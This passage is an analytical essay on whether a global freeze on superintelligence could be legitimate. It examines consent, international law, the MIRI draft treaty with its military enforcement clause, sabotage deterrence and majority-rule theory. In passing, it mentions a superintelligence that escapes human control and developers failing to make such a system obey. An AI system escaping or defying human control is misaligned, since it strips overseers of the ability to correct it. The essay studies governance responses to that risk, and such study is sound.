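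Reaching agreement becomes so much harder near the end because the others need each remaining member's consent and can't get it from anyone else. If 192 of the UN's 193 members had accepted a freeze, the last could demand almost the whole benefit in return for its consent. Even without such tactics, if each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only 14 per cent.

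Compensation can help win consent. In their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a change worth making should produce enough gain to pay the losers for their agreement, as when neighbours help a factory pay to clean up its smoke. States could offer a leading AI power a guaranteed share of whatever superintelligence eventually produces. But payments would tempt other states to start programmes just to be paid for stopping them. Money also can't replace the years a patient loses, or persuade a libertarian who thinks no world body has the right to make the offer.

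Buchanan and Tullock expect a rational person to insist on near-unanimity for collective decisions that could severely harm them. A freeze could severely harm a dying patient, but unrestrained development could do the same to everybody else, and requiring near-unanimity protects only against the freeze. Buchanan and Tullock think people might unanimously adopt a less demanding rule for future decisions, since nobody knows yet which ones they will win or lose. This works for a long series of votes on roads and schools, but a freeze on superintelligence may be a single decision, and the US government already knows that American companies are ahead.

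### What one veto does

If a freeze needs everyone's agreement, one objector can prevent it. Development then continues, even though not everyone has agreed to that either. If development needed everyone's agreement instead, one frightened person could stop it worldwide.

In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Douglas Rae (1975) concludes that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, and that people cannot avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others. He quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that government inaction is as much a policy choice as action. He remarks that a unanimity rule would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child went hungry. Whether the world stops or continues developing superintelligence, some people will have to live with a result they rejected.

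Opponents of a freeze can reply that the two cases differ, because companies that carry on aren't commanding anyone. A developer in California doesn't claim a right to be obeyed by a farmer in Kenya, but a freeze agency claims that right over the developer. This reply succeeds only if people need consent to give orders but not to expose others to serious danger. Buchanan and Tullock's costs don't depend on this distinction, since they include losses imposed by a neighbour's chimney as well as those imposed by a majority.

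### Whose consent does a government give?

In practice, governments would consent on people's behalf, and a treaty generally binds only the states that join it. Hume pointed out that a majority of seven hundred people settled the English succession in 1689 for nearly ten million. In the United States today, 67 senators can approve a treaty for about 340 million people.

Director thinks an elected representative's agreement counts as the voters' own, because they freely gave that person the power to decide. This is hard to believe of people who voted for somebody else. Wolff doubts it even of the winner's supporters, since a deputy who votes without instructions on an issue nobody raised at the election is not expressing their will. A referendum would let voters decide the issue themselves, but the losing side would still not have consented. More than a third of Americans in FLI's poll did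 not back a ban. A government's refusal to join a freeze represents its people no better than its agreement would, as the American government's position suggests.

Autocracies are a harder case. Director calls it domination when an unelected ruler accepts principles for people who never gave the ruler that power. Rawls was more permissive, and allowed representatives of "decent" but undemocratic peoples to agree on their behalf. Director accepts that the Pope can speak for Catholics, though they didn't elect him, because they believe he has that authority. Some citizens of an autocracy may believe the same of their rulers. But where a state imprisons its critics, outsiders can't easily tell belief from fear, and the critics themselves plainly haven't agreed. An autocrat's signature could still help make a freeze work by putting the country's laboratories under control, but it wouldn't show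 that the people had consented.

### Children and future generations

Even a unanimous freeze would soon bind people who had not agreed to it. Locke held that parents cannot bind their children by any compact, and that each child becomes free to choose a government as an adult. More than 100 million people turn eighteen every year. Hume thought newcomers should mostly conform to the established order for the sake of stability, because people are born and die continuously. If generations replaced one another all at once, like silkworms or butterflies, he thought each could choose its own constitution.

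One compromise is to make the freeze lapse unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should expire after nineteen years, so that the dead would not govern the living. Renewal would give new adults a vote, but those who lost the vote would still not have consented, and neither would people who are not yet born.

Continued development lacks these people's consent just as a freeze does. Later generations could lift a freeze if the enforcing agency let them, whereas if development caused extinction, nobody would be left to reconsider. But a freeze would also be irreversible for a child who died of a disease that superintelligence might have cured.

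A government might claim to consent to a freeze on children's behalf, as parents do when they agree to surgery for children who can't decide for themselves. A parent's agreement is acceptable because the operation is good for the child. The government's consent would likewise depend on whether a freeze serves children's interests, and adults disagree about that.

The unborn raise a further problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A long freeze would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would eventually be born. Someone born fifty years into the freeze could hardly say that it had left them worse off, because without it they would probably never have existed. If humanity went extinct, there would be no unborn person to complain either. Rawls's representatives, who don't know which generation they belong to, can speak for people who will exist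 whatever happens, but it is unclear whether they can speak for people whose existence depends on the choice. This problem doesn't arise for the more than two billion children already alive. They have the most years at stake with or without a freeze, and neither side can claim their consent.

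## What does international law allow against states that refuse?

Under international law, a state that refuses to join a freeze is usually not bound by it. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. A state that stayed out of a treaty freezing superintelligence would be as free to build it as before, however many others had ratified.

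States that support a freeze could still put pressure on a state that refuses. They may stop selling it chips, deny visas to its engineers or cut off aid even if it has broken no obligation, unless a trade agreement or other treaty forbids this. Stronger measures, such as suspending a treaty with that state, are normally lawful only as countermeasures, which are peaceful responses to a state that has broken an obligation. Whether these measures are lawful therefore depends largely on whether a state can be obliged to stop developing a technology without having agreed to do so.

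### Duties that arise without a signature

Customary law can bind a state that never expressly agreed to it. It forms when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it, and a state that stays silent during that time is bound by the result. Under the persistent-objector rule, a state is exempt if it objects clearly while the custom is forming and keeps objecting. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied a version of this rule in 1951, when it held that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it.

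A customary ban on superintelligence would probably fail before anyone needed that exception. The ICJ held in 1969 that the practice behind a new custom must include the practice of the states it specially affects, which for AI means at least the United States and China. In 1996 the court found, by eleven votes to three, that custom did not comprehensively ban nuclear weapons, although General Assembly resolutions had repeatedly condemned their use. This was partly because a small number of states had relied on nuclear deterrence all along, which kept the custom from forming.

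*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI and to cooperate in doing so. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle, which it considers established international law and which calls for action against severe risks before there is conclusive evidence of how likely they are. An article in Just Security similarly finds it arguable that states must exercise care when they let companies develop AI agents on their territory. If these arguments are right, a government that let its companies build superintelligence without safeguards would already be breaking the law, and countermeasures against it could be lawful. But lawyers have disputed the status of the precautionary principle for decades, and the United States has long denied that it is a binding rule. A duty to regulate AI also wouldn't require states to stop developing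 it, so a government that licensed and tested its developers could claim to have complied.

A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm by persistently objecting to it. Such a norm is a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. South Africa defended apartheid for decades and gained no exemption from the rule against it. According to the UN's International Law Commission, a very large and representative majority of states can establish a peremptory norm, so no single state has a veto. The commission's 2022 list of examples includes the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture, practices that hardly any government openly defends. A ban on building superintelligence could join them only after most governments had come to see building it as similarly indefensible, and by then few dissenting states would be left to bind. The list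 also includes the prohibition of aggression, which limits what a coalition could do to enforce a freeze.

### Legislation by the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind states much faster. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out its decisions, and when the Council identifies a threat to peace, it can impose duties on all of them. It usually does this in response to a particular crisis, but Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, was closer to a general law. A few months earlier, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had admitted to selling nuclear technology abroad, and the Council wanted to close gaps that the weapons treaties had left. It ordered every state, with no end date, to refuse support to private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such groups' activities, and to control the relevant materials and exports.

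India, which had stayed out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and had no seat on the Council that year, said it would not accept any reading of the resolution that imposed obligations from treaties it had not joined. This objection had little legal effect, because India had accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. But that consent is weak, since a government that joined in 1945 can hardly have had export controls on missile parts in mind, let alone limits on training AI.

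Resolution 1540 is a partial model for a freeze on superintelligence because it concerns private actors, and private companies do most of the work on advanced AI. A similar resolution could require every government to outlaw large training runs by companies in its territory. But the Council took care not to disarm states, and Resolution 1540 leaves the nuclear powers' arsenals alone. A resolution with the same limit would let a government that wanted superintelligence run the project itself.

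The larger obstacle is the veto. A binding resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block it. The Council could therefore impose a freeze on the other 188 member states, which share only ten temporary seats, but not on the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. As long as the United States rejects global controls on AI, the Council can't overrule it.

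### How earlier bans treated their opponents

The NPT shows that a majority can bind dissenting parties indefinitely if those parties agreed in advance to let the majority decide. The treaty took effect in 1970 and required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 more than 100 of the nearly 180 parties sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension. Others feared that a permanent treaty would remove any pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm, and several Arab states objected that Israel had not joined. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, recording only that a majority supported doing so.

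The majority could have won a vote but bargained instead, and the conference also adopted disarmament principles and a resolution on the Middle East. The reluctant parties had accepted the majority clause when they joined and could still withdraw, as North Korea later announced it was doing. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, had never joined, so the 1995 decision gave them no new duties.

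The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Whenever consensus fails, two thirds of the parties voting can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. So far the parties have made every such change by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

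The Protocol's founders used trade restrictions and money to persuade other states to join. Parties had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990, but non-parties that could show they were complying anyway were exempt. China and India, which were expanding their use of the chemicals, refused to join without help with the cost. In 1990 the parties created a fund for poorer countries, with a first budget of $160 million that would rise to $240 million if both countries joined, and both soon did. Every UN member has since ratified the Protocol. Nobody had to claim a right to bind dissenting states, because the parties had given those states good reasons to agree.

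AI would make that bargain far more expensive. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the market for the ozone-depleting chemicals, around $10 billion, with the $4 trillion value of a single chip company, Nvidia. Comparing sales with stock market value exaggerates the difference, but Nvidia's sales alone had already passed $100 billion a year. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, whereas it is hard to see what a company would sell in place of superintelligence.

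The UN's attempt to ban human cloning failed although nearly every government opposed cloning to produce babies. France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban such cloning in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain and Belgium wanted to allow. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. On 8 March 2005 the Assembly settled for a declaration instead of a treaty. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", which leaves open which forms those are. The declaration passed by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions.

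That was 71 per cent of the votes for or against, but only 44 per cent of the UN's members, and the declaration is not binding. Britain voted against it and said it would go on supporting the research. China, India, Japan and South Korea also voted against it. By insisting on the wider ban, the majority lost the chance of a binding narrow one. Supporters of a freeze could repeat that mistake by holding out for a ban on all advanced AI rather than accepting one on superintelligence alone.

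The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted in 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The same day, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law, in order to protect their position as persistent objectors. The treaty has been in force since January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A technology freeze that most of the world adopted against the wishes of the United States and China would probably have a similar effect on them.

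### A draft treaty

By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts with a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the treaty as an example of such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

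The draft would prohibit any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations. That is somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024, so companies could not repeat some of the work they had already done. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval for runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Smaller runs would need no permission. Within 120 days, governments would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to monitoring. On 16 such chips, a run at the lower threshold would take about a week and one at the upper limit about two years.

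Limits on computing alone would gradually stop working, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve after five years what would take 243 times as much computing at the start. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and forbids states to fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. States would have to penalize researchers who broke the rules, so dissenting engineers would be treated more harshly than dissenting states. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest exploring whether deliberately seeking superintelligence could become a crime against humanity.

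### Who would control it

An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would control the agreement. It could admit other members, and each member would have a veto. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them. Scher and colleagues comment that such revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the draft would at first require the support of only those two governments.

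The draft treaty would let the United States and China tighten the limits on Brazil or India, or abolish them for everyone, without any other state's vote. This would probably be lawful. An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise, and any state joining this one would have accepted that clause. However, the clause protects dissenters much less than the earlier precedents do. The NPT's extension needed a majority of all parties, and an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol needs majorities of both richer and poorer countries.

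The veto would also let either founder block enforcement of the treaty against itself. The Council would need consensus to inspect a suspected secret site or to find that a party had broken the rules, and the voting rule makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Each founder's intelligence services would watch the other founder, which might reassure both, but a third country that suspected either one would have no comparable protection.

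Scher and colleagues say that this structure reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and that the agreement can adapt faster if few states have to approve a change. That may well explain why the two governments would sign, but it gives nobody else a reason to think they have a right to rule. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* says that legitimacy requires that those who must comply have had some part in shaping the rules. It makes this point against a club that leaves out autocracies, but the criticism applies equally to a club of two states.

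Scher and colleagues answer the charge that the plan would enable authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. They admit that governments could abuse centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they argue that, on the present course, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research, and they suggest safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and shared international control.

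The reply is only partly convincing. Those few people would control superintelligence only if it obeyed them, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make it do so. On their view, the present course is therefore more likely to end in extinction than in dictatorship, so the case for the treaty has to rest mainly on the danger of extinction. They also compare the treaty with largely unregulated development, while many governments want development to continue under public oversight. Their safeguards deal more with how governments would treat their own citizens than with how two governments would treat the rest of the world.

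### Article XII

Article XII allows parties to act against a state or group that defies the treaty, including one that never joined. If there is credible evidence that someone is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence, or is about to, a party may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, parties must first try milder steps such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The draft forbids using Protective Actions for conquest or regime change, and requires the attacker to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but a Council member that carried out the attack could veto a finding against itself.

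Article XII is broader than it looks because, under the draft's definitions, unauthorized training above the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. If a government outside the treaty trained a model slightly larger than DeepSeek's from 2024 for tax administration, it would meet the description of a legitimate target, whatever its intentions. The draft allows the treaty's technical body to exempt safe uses, but a government that had rejected the treaty would have to ask that body for permission.

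Parties would agree not to treat these actions as aggression. This might have some legal force between parties, since a state can consent to foreign troops on its soil. Members of the African Union, for example, accepted in 2000 that the Union may intervene in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But outsiders would not have consented, and no group of states can exempt itself from the prohibition of aggression. Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition. Allies may defend one another against an attack, but their alliance gives them no new rights over a state that hasn't attacked anyone.

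### Would it be self-defence?

A coalition could use force against an outsider without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may act before an attack begins, but they disagree about how early. The traditional standard comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote of the 1837 British raid on the steamer *Caroline* that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work, and proportionate to the attack it is meant to stop.

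Article XII also uses the word "imminently", but applies it to the start of the forbidden work. A state could strike because its neighbour was about to begin training a model, months before the model could harm anyone and without evidence that it ever would.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban by military force. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. The American government told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

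When Israel attacked, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The day before, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. But the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had concluded in March that Iran wasn't building one. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, argued that even if states may act against an imminent attack, Israel's attack was illegal on the public evidence, because nothing showed that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a weapon it did not yet have. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany treated the strikes as a new stage in an existing war, which would make imminence less important. Others thought a state may strike when it has its last chance to stop an attack, even if that attack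 is some way off.

A coalition attacking a data centre would have a weaker case than Israel or the United States had for attacking Iran. Iran had joined the NPT and, according to the IAEA's board, broken its promises, and it had exchanged missile fire with Israel the year before. A state that had refused to join a freeze would have broken no promise and might not be in conflict with anyone. The last-window argument fits superintelligence better, since it might be too late to act once it existed. But that argument applies to an enemy who intends to attack, and a government building superintelligence may instead expect to use it to cure diseases.

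Perhaps intentions shouldn't matter if the result is extinction. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) reads the ICJ's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment as making an operation's "scale and effects" decisive, whatever the weapon or intention. An AI that killed everyone would certainly meet that test. But a training run in itself harms no one, and in 2003 the ICJ treated intention as relevant when it asked whether Iran had laid a mine specifically to harm American ships. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard defend pre-emptive force against grave threats that are not yet imminent, but they do so in an argument about letting AI systems authorize it, and they call their own position highly provocative.

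Scher's argument for halting early makes the legal case harder still. He compares developing AI to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, with no way of knowing how close the edge is. That uncertainty is a good reason to halt, but it also means no one can show that a particular training run is about to cause a disaster.

Necessity would often be hard to establish too. Scher estimates that about three factories make nearly all of the most important components for AI chips, so a coalition that controlled them could usually slow a refusing state by cutting off its supply. If the state already had enough chips, force might be the only effective option left. But the draft allows parties to skip the milder steps in "time-sensitive situations", and almost any situation in a race to superintelligence could look time-sensitive.

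To judge proportionality, lawyers ask whether the force goes beyond what is needed to stop the attack. A strike on one isolated data centre might pass that test if the threat were real. Counting expected deaths instead would barely limit the use of force. Scher and colleagues take a 10 per cent chance of extinction as reason enough to act, which amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, and nearly any war would be proportionate on that basis.

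The Security Council has already considered a similar case. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, saying that it was preventing a nuclear threat to its existence. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists would rely on threats without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a system in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call such threats "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this criticism mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. If so, China could lawfully sabotage a data centre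 in Texas whose owners were trying to build superintelligence first, which the American government would be very unlikely to accept.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists earlier examples of sabotage, including the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These cases do little to establish a legal right to sabotage. The Allies were already at war with Germany. The operations against North Korea were secret, and a government that hides what it has done isn't claiming a legal right to do it.

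The law on covert cyber sabotage is less settled than the law on bombing. According to an article in Lawfare, Britain does not accept that international law currently has a general rule of sovereignty prohibiting remote operations in another country's computers. On that view, corrupting a training run without causing physical damage might be lawful, unless it counted as coercive intervention in another state's affairs. It probably would, because its purpose is to make a government give up something it is entitled to do.

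### What lawyers proposed in 2026

International lawyers sought to regulate AI through agreement. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, cited technology executives' warnings in calling for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under Barack Obama. Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and independently audit.

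A post on Völkerrechtsblog calls for a dedicated AI institution modelled on the IAEA, and notes that China formally proposed an international body for AI in July 2025. IAEA inspectors work under agreements with individual states, so a similar AI agency could verify compliance in states that had joined but would have no right to enter one that hadn't. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes Jon Truby's call for a legal and diplomatic plan for a superintelligence that escapes human control. He asks who could legitimately speak for humanity in dealing with it. A freeze raises the same question earlier, in a dispute between humans.

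### Lawful and legitimate

The day after the American strikes on Iran, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that one could regard destroying Iran's nuclear facilities as legitimate but that the strikes had no legal basis. An independent commission had similarly called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo illegal but legitimate. Someone who believed that a laboratory was about to cause human extinction could say the same about bombing it. That would be a moral argument, and a coalition that relied on it would have to defend it without invoking Article 51.

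A freeze could also be lawful without being legitimate. The Security Council could impose one on states that had no vote, or a parliament could ratify MIRI's draft treaty, which two foreign governments could then rewrite. Dissenting citizens would have few legal grounds to object. The UN's covenant on economic, social and cultural rights requires its parties to respect the freedom that scientific research needs, but it also lets them restrict that freedom by law for the general welfare.

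Under the law of treaties, a state's refusal also counts whether or not its government represents its people. A dictator's refusal to join a freeze has the same effect under Article 34 as a refusal that followed a referendum, and a refusal by tiny Tuvalu has the same effect as one by India.

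## Could a majority of the world bind the rest?

Counting each person's vote would probably seem more natural to most people than giving Tuvalu's refusal the same weight as India's. If most of the world's people voted to stop developing superintelligence, the objectors would look like the losing side in an election, which usually isn't entitled to ignore the result.

Whether the comparison holds depends on why anyone should accept losing a vote. The main arguments for majority rule are that it is fair to voters, that it lets people get their way more often, that the majority is more likely to be right, and that it treats people as equals. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and a world vote on a freeze would not meet several of them.

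### Fairness between voters

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) sets them out. The rule must produce a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. It must give everyone's vote the same weight. It must treat both options alike, so that if a number of votes is enough for one, it is enough for the other. Finally, extra support must never harm an option, and one voter changing sides must be enough to break a tie.

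A two-thirds requirement for a freeze fails these conditions because a freeze then needs more votes than carrying on does. A veto for the United States also fails them, because it gives one voter more weight than the others.

May's theorem shows how a group should vote if it values the theorem's four conditions, but not whom the group may bind. A book club could meet all four conditions while voting on what its neighbours should read, and the neighbours would still not be bound by the result.

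The theorem also covers only two options, and a decision about a freeze can involve more. Suppose three equally large groups must choose between carrying on, a five-year pause and a permanent ban. The most frightened group prefers a ban, then a pause. The second group wants a pause but would rather carry on than stop forever. The third wants to carry on but would choose a ban over a pause, because it thinks a short pause would only let rivals catch up. Two groups then prefer a ban to a pause, two prefer a pause to carrying on, and two prefer carrying on to a ban. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. Political scientists disagree about how often such cycles occur in practice.

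### How often people get their way

Douglas Rae, who doubted that unanimity was possible, also argued for majority rule from self-interest. If you have to choose a voting rule before you know what the votes will be about, and you and everyone else are equally likely to favour or oppose each proposal, majority rule gives you the best chance of getting the outcome you favour. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

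If you are one of three voters who each decide as if by tossing a coin, you lose under majority rule only when both of the others disagree with you. That happens a quarter of the time, so you get your way 75 per cent of the time. If change needs unanimity, you always get your way when you oppose a proposal, but only a quarter of the time when you favour one, because both of the others must agree. You are equally likely to oppose or favour a proposal, so overall you get your way 62.5 per cent of the time.

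Most of that advantage comes from the small number of voters. If five billion people voted at random, majority rule would satisfy each of them about 50.0006 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under unanimity. In a large electorate, majority rule does noticeably better only when opinion is lopsided. For example, if 60 per cent of people favour one side, majority rule gives that 60 per cent what they want.

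The theorem covers how often people win but not how much they care. Suppose a freeze would benefit two voters by 1 each and harm the third by 5. The two would adopt it by majority vote, although the total harm exceeds the total benefit. In a world vote, billions of mildly worried people could likewise outvote patients who need a cure soon, or billions who were mildly hopeful about new products could outvote those who expected the technology to kill them.

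Voluntary voting may partly correct for this. According to a model in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, when voting takes some effort, people with more at stake turn out at higher rates, so in large elections majority rule selects the option with the greater total benefit. But many seriously ill people would find it hard to vote. The correction also disappears when governments vote, since a government can't express strong feelings through higher turnout.

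Rae's argument also assumes that people don't keep ending up on the same side. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that majority rule is best for voters in many settings, but that another rule can be better for all of them when their preferences are correlated. The three voters illustrate part of the difficulty. If two of them always agree and the third always disagrees, the third never gets their way under majority rule. Under unanimity nothing would ever change, but each voter would get their way half the time.

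The biggest problem for a freeze is that an AI company facing a single vote on whether it may continue its main business already knows which side it is on. This kind of advance knowledge also weakened Buchanan and Tullock's case for relaxing unanimity.

### The majority's chance of being right

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made a more ambitious argument in 1785. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, and the voters' errors are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 10,001 voters who are each right only 51 per cent of the time, the figure is about 98 per cent.

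On those assumptions, opponents of a freeze who lost a world vote should conclude that they were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* finds this suspicious, because opponents would have to change their minds as well as comply. Even scientists do not usually abandon a view just because most of their colleagues reject it.

The weakest assumption is that voters' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't make them independent, because voters who never speak to each other may still have seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the evidence about superintelligence is good. If each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right when the evidence is good and a 40 per cent chance when it is misleading, the average voter is right 61 per cent of the time. The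 majority of a huge electorate is almost certain to be right when the evidence is good and wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 70 per cent of the time, and adding another billion voters doesn't help.

Treating such voters as independent leads to absurd results. On Condorcet's assumptions, the strength of the evidence depends on how many more votes one side receives, whatever the total. If voters are right 51 per cent of the time and both answers seem equally likely beforehand, a lead of 74 votes makes the larger side 95 per cent likely to be right. This would be true even if four billion people voted against a freeze and four billion and 74 voted for it.

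Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that considering only voters who face the same evidence, so that their remaining errors are independent, undermines the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. For some bodies of evidence, most people are more likely to be wrong.

Superintelligence could easily be such a case, because nobody has experience of it and much of the relevant evidence comes from a few companies with a stake in the answer. The theorem cannot be used to work out whether voters are right more or less than half the time. If each voter were right 49 per cent of the time instead of 51, the majority in a vote of 10,001 people would be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

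Whether to impose a freeze is also only partly a question of fact. A dying patient and a healthy thirty-year-old may agree on the probability of extinction and still vote differently, without either making an error that other people's votes could correct.

### An equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument doesn't require the majority to be right. Its central principle, which he calls public equality in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, is that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals. Everyone is biased towards their own interests and often misunderstands other people's, so no one can expect others to accept their own judgement of what is fair. Giving each person an equal say treats people as equals in a way everyone can recognize, even if they dislike the result.

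Christiano concludes that people who disobey a democratic decision because they think it unjust claim a greater say than everyone else. This is probably the best majoritarian reply to an engineer who thinks the danger of superintelligence is overblown. She may be right, but if she built superintelligence despite a democratic decision to freeze it, she would be deciding for eight billion people.

The engineer could answer that the same principle limits what the majority may do. Christiano argues that democracy and liberal rights both rest on public equality, so a majority loses its authority if it takes away other people's votes or basic freedoms. A ban on large training runs probably respects that limit, since it applies to everyone and leaves people free to argue against it. A ban on teaching or publishing research, which MIRI's draft treaty includes, is much harder to defend on this basis.

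A group that always loses votes presents a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the existence of such a persistent minority violates public equality even if the majority means well, because the minority never gets to correct the majority's biases. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that members of a persistent minority have less power than other voters even though each has one vote. He therefore rejects the common view that federalism and other checks on majorities are departures from democracy.

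In a world parliament, opponents of a freeze might lose on superintelligence but win on taxes, trade or medical research, so they would not necessarily be a persistent minority. But present proposals would set up an agency that deals only with the freeze. Opponents who lost its votes would have no other issues to win on, and annual renewals might produce the same losers every year. The usual remedy is to let the minority govern itself on the disputed subject, but a freeze may fail if even one territory is exempt.

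Christiano has argued in other work that people are owed an equal say only where they have roughly equal stakes. Extinction nearly meets that condition, since it would kill everyone, although the young would lose more years. The burdens of a freeze would be much less equal. If it lasted five years, most of the world might hardly notice, while some patients would die and some companies would close. So public equality supports a world vote on whether to accept a risk of extinction more strongly than a vote on who should bear the burdens of avoiding it, but a freeze decides both.

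### Who gets to vote?

All these arguments depend on a demos, the group of people entitled to take part in the decision. A vote cannot settle who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who could vote.

One proposal gives a say to everyone affected by a decision. The principle suits superintelligence better than most subjects, because both building it and banning it could determine whether almost anyone lives or dies. A Kenyan farmer would have a claim to be heard about what a laboratory in California does. But it is hard to limit which decisions the principle covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of buying a candy bar, which affects a poor person in South Asia if the buyer could have sent them the money instead. "A say" may also mean less than a vote. If American factories cause acid rain in Canada, the Canadian government can negotiate with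 Washington without Canadians voting in American elections. Kenya could negotiate over AI in the same way, though with much less to bargain with, but negotiation would not give any majority the right to bind others.

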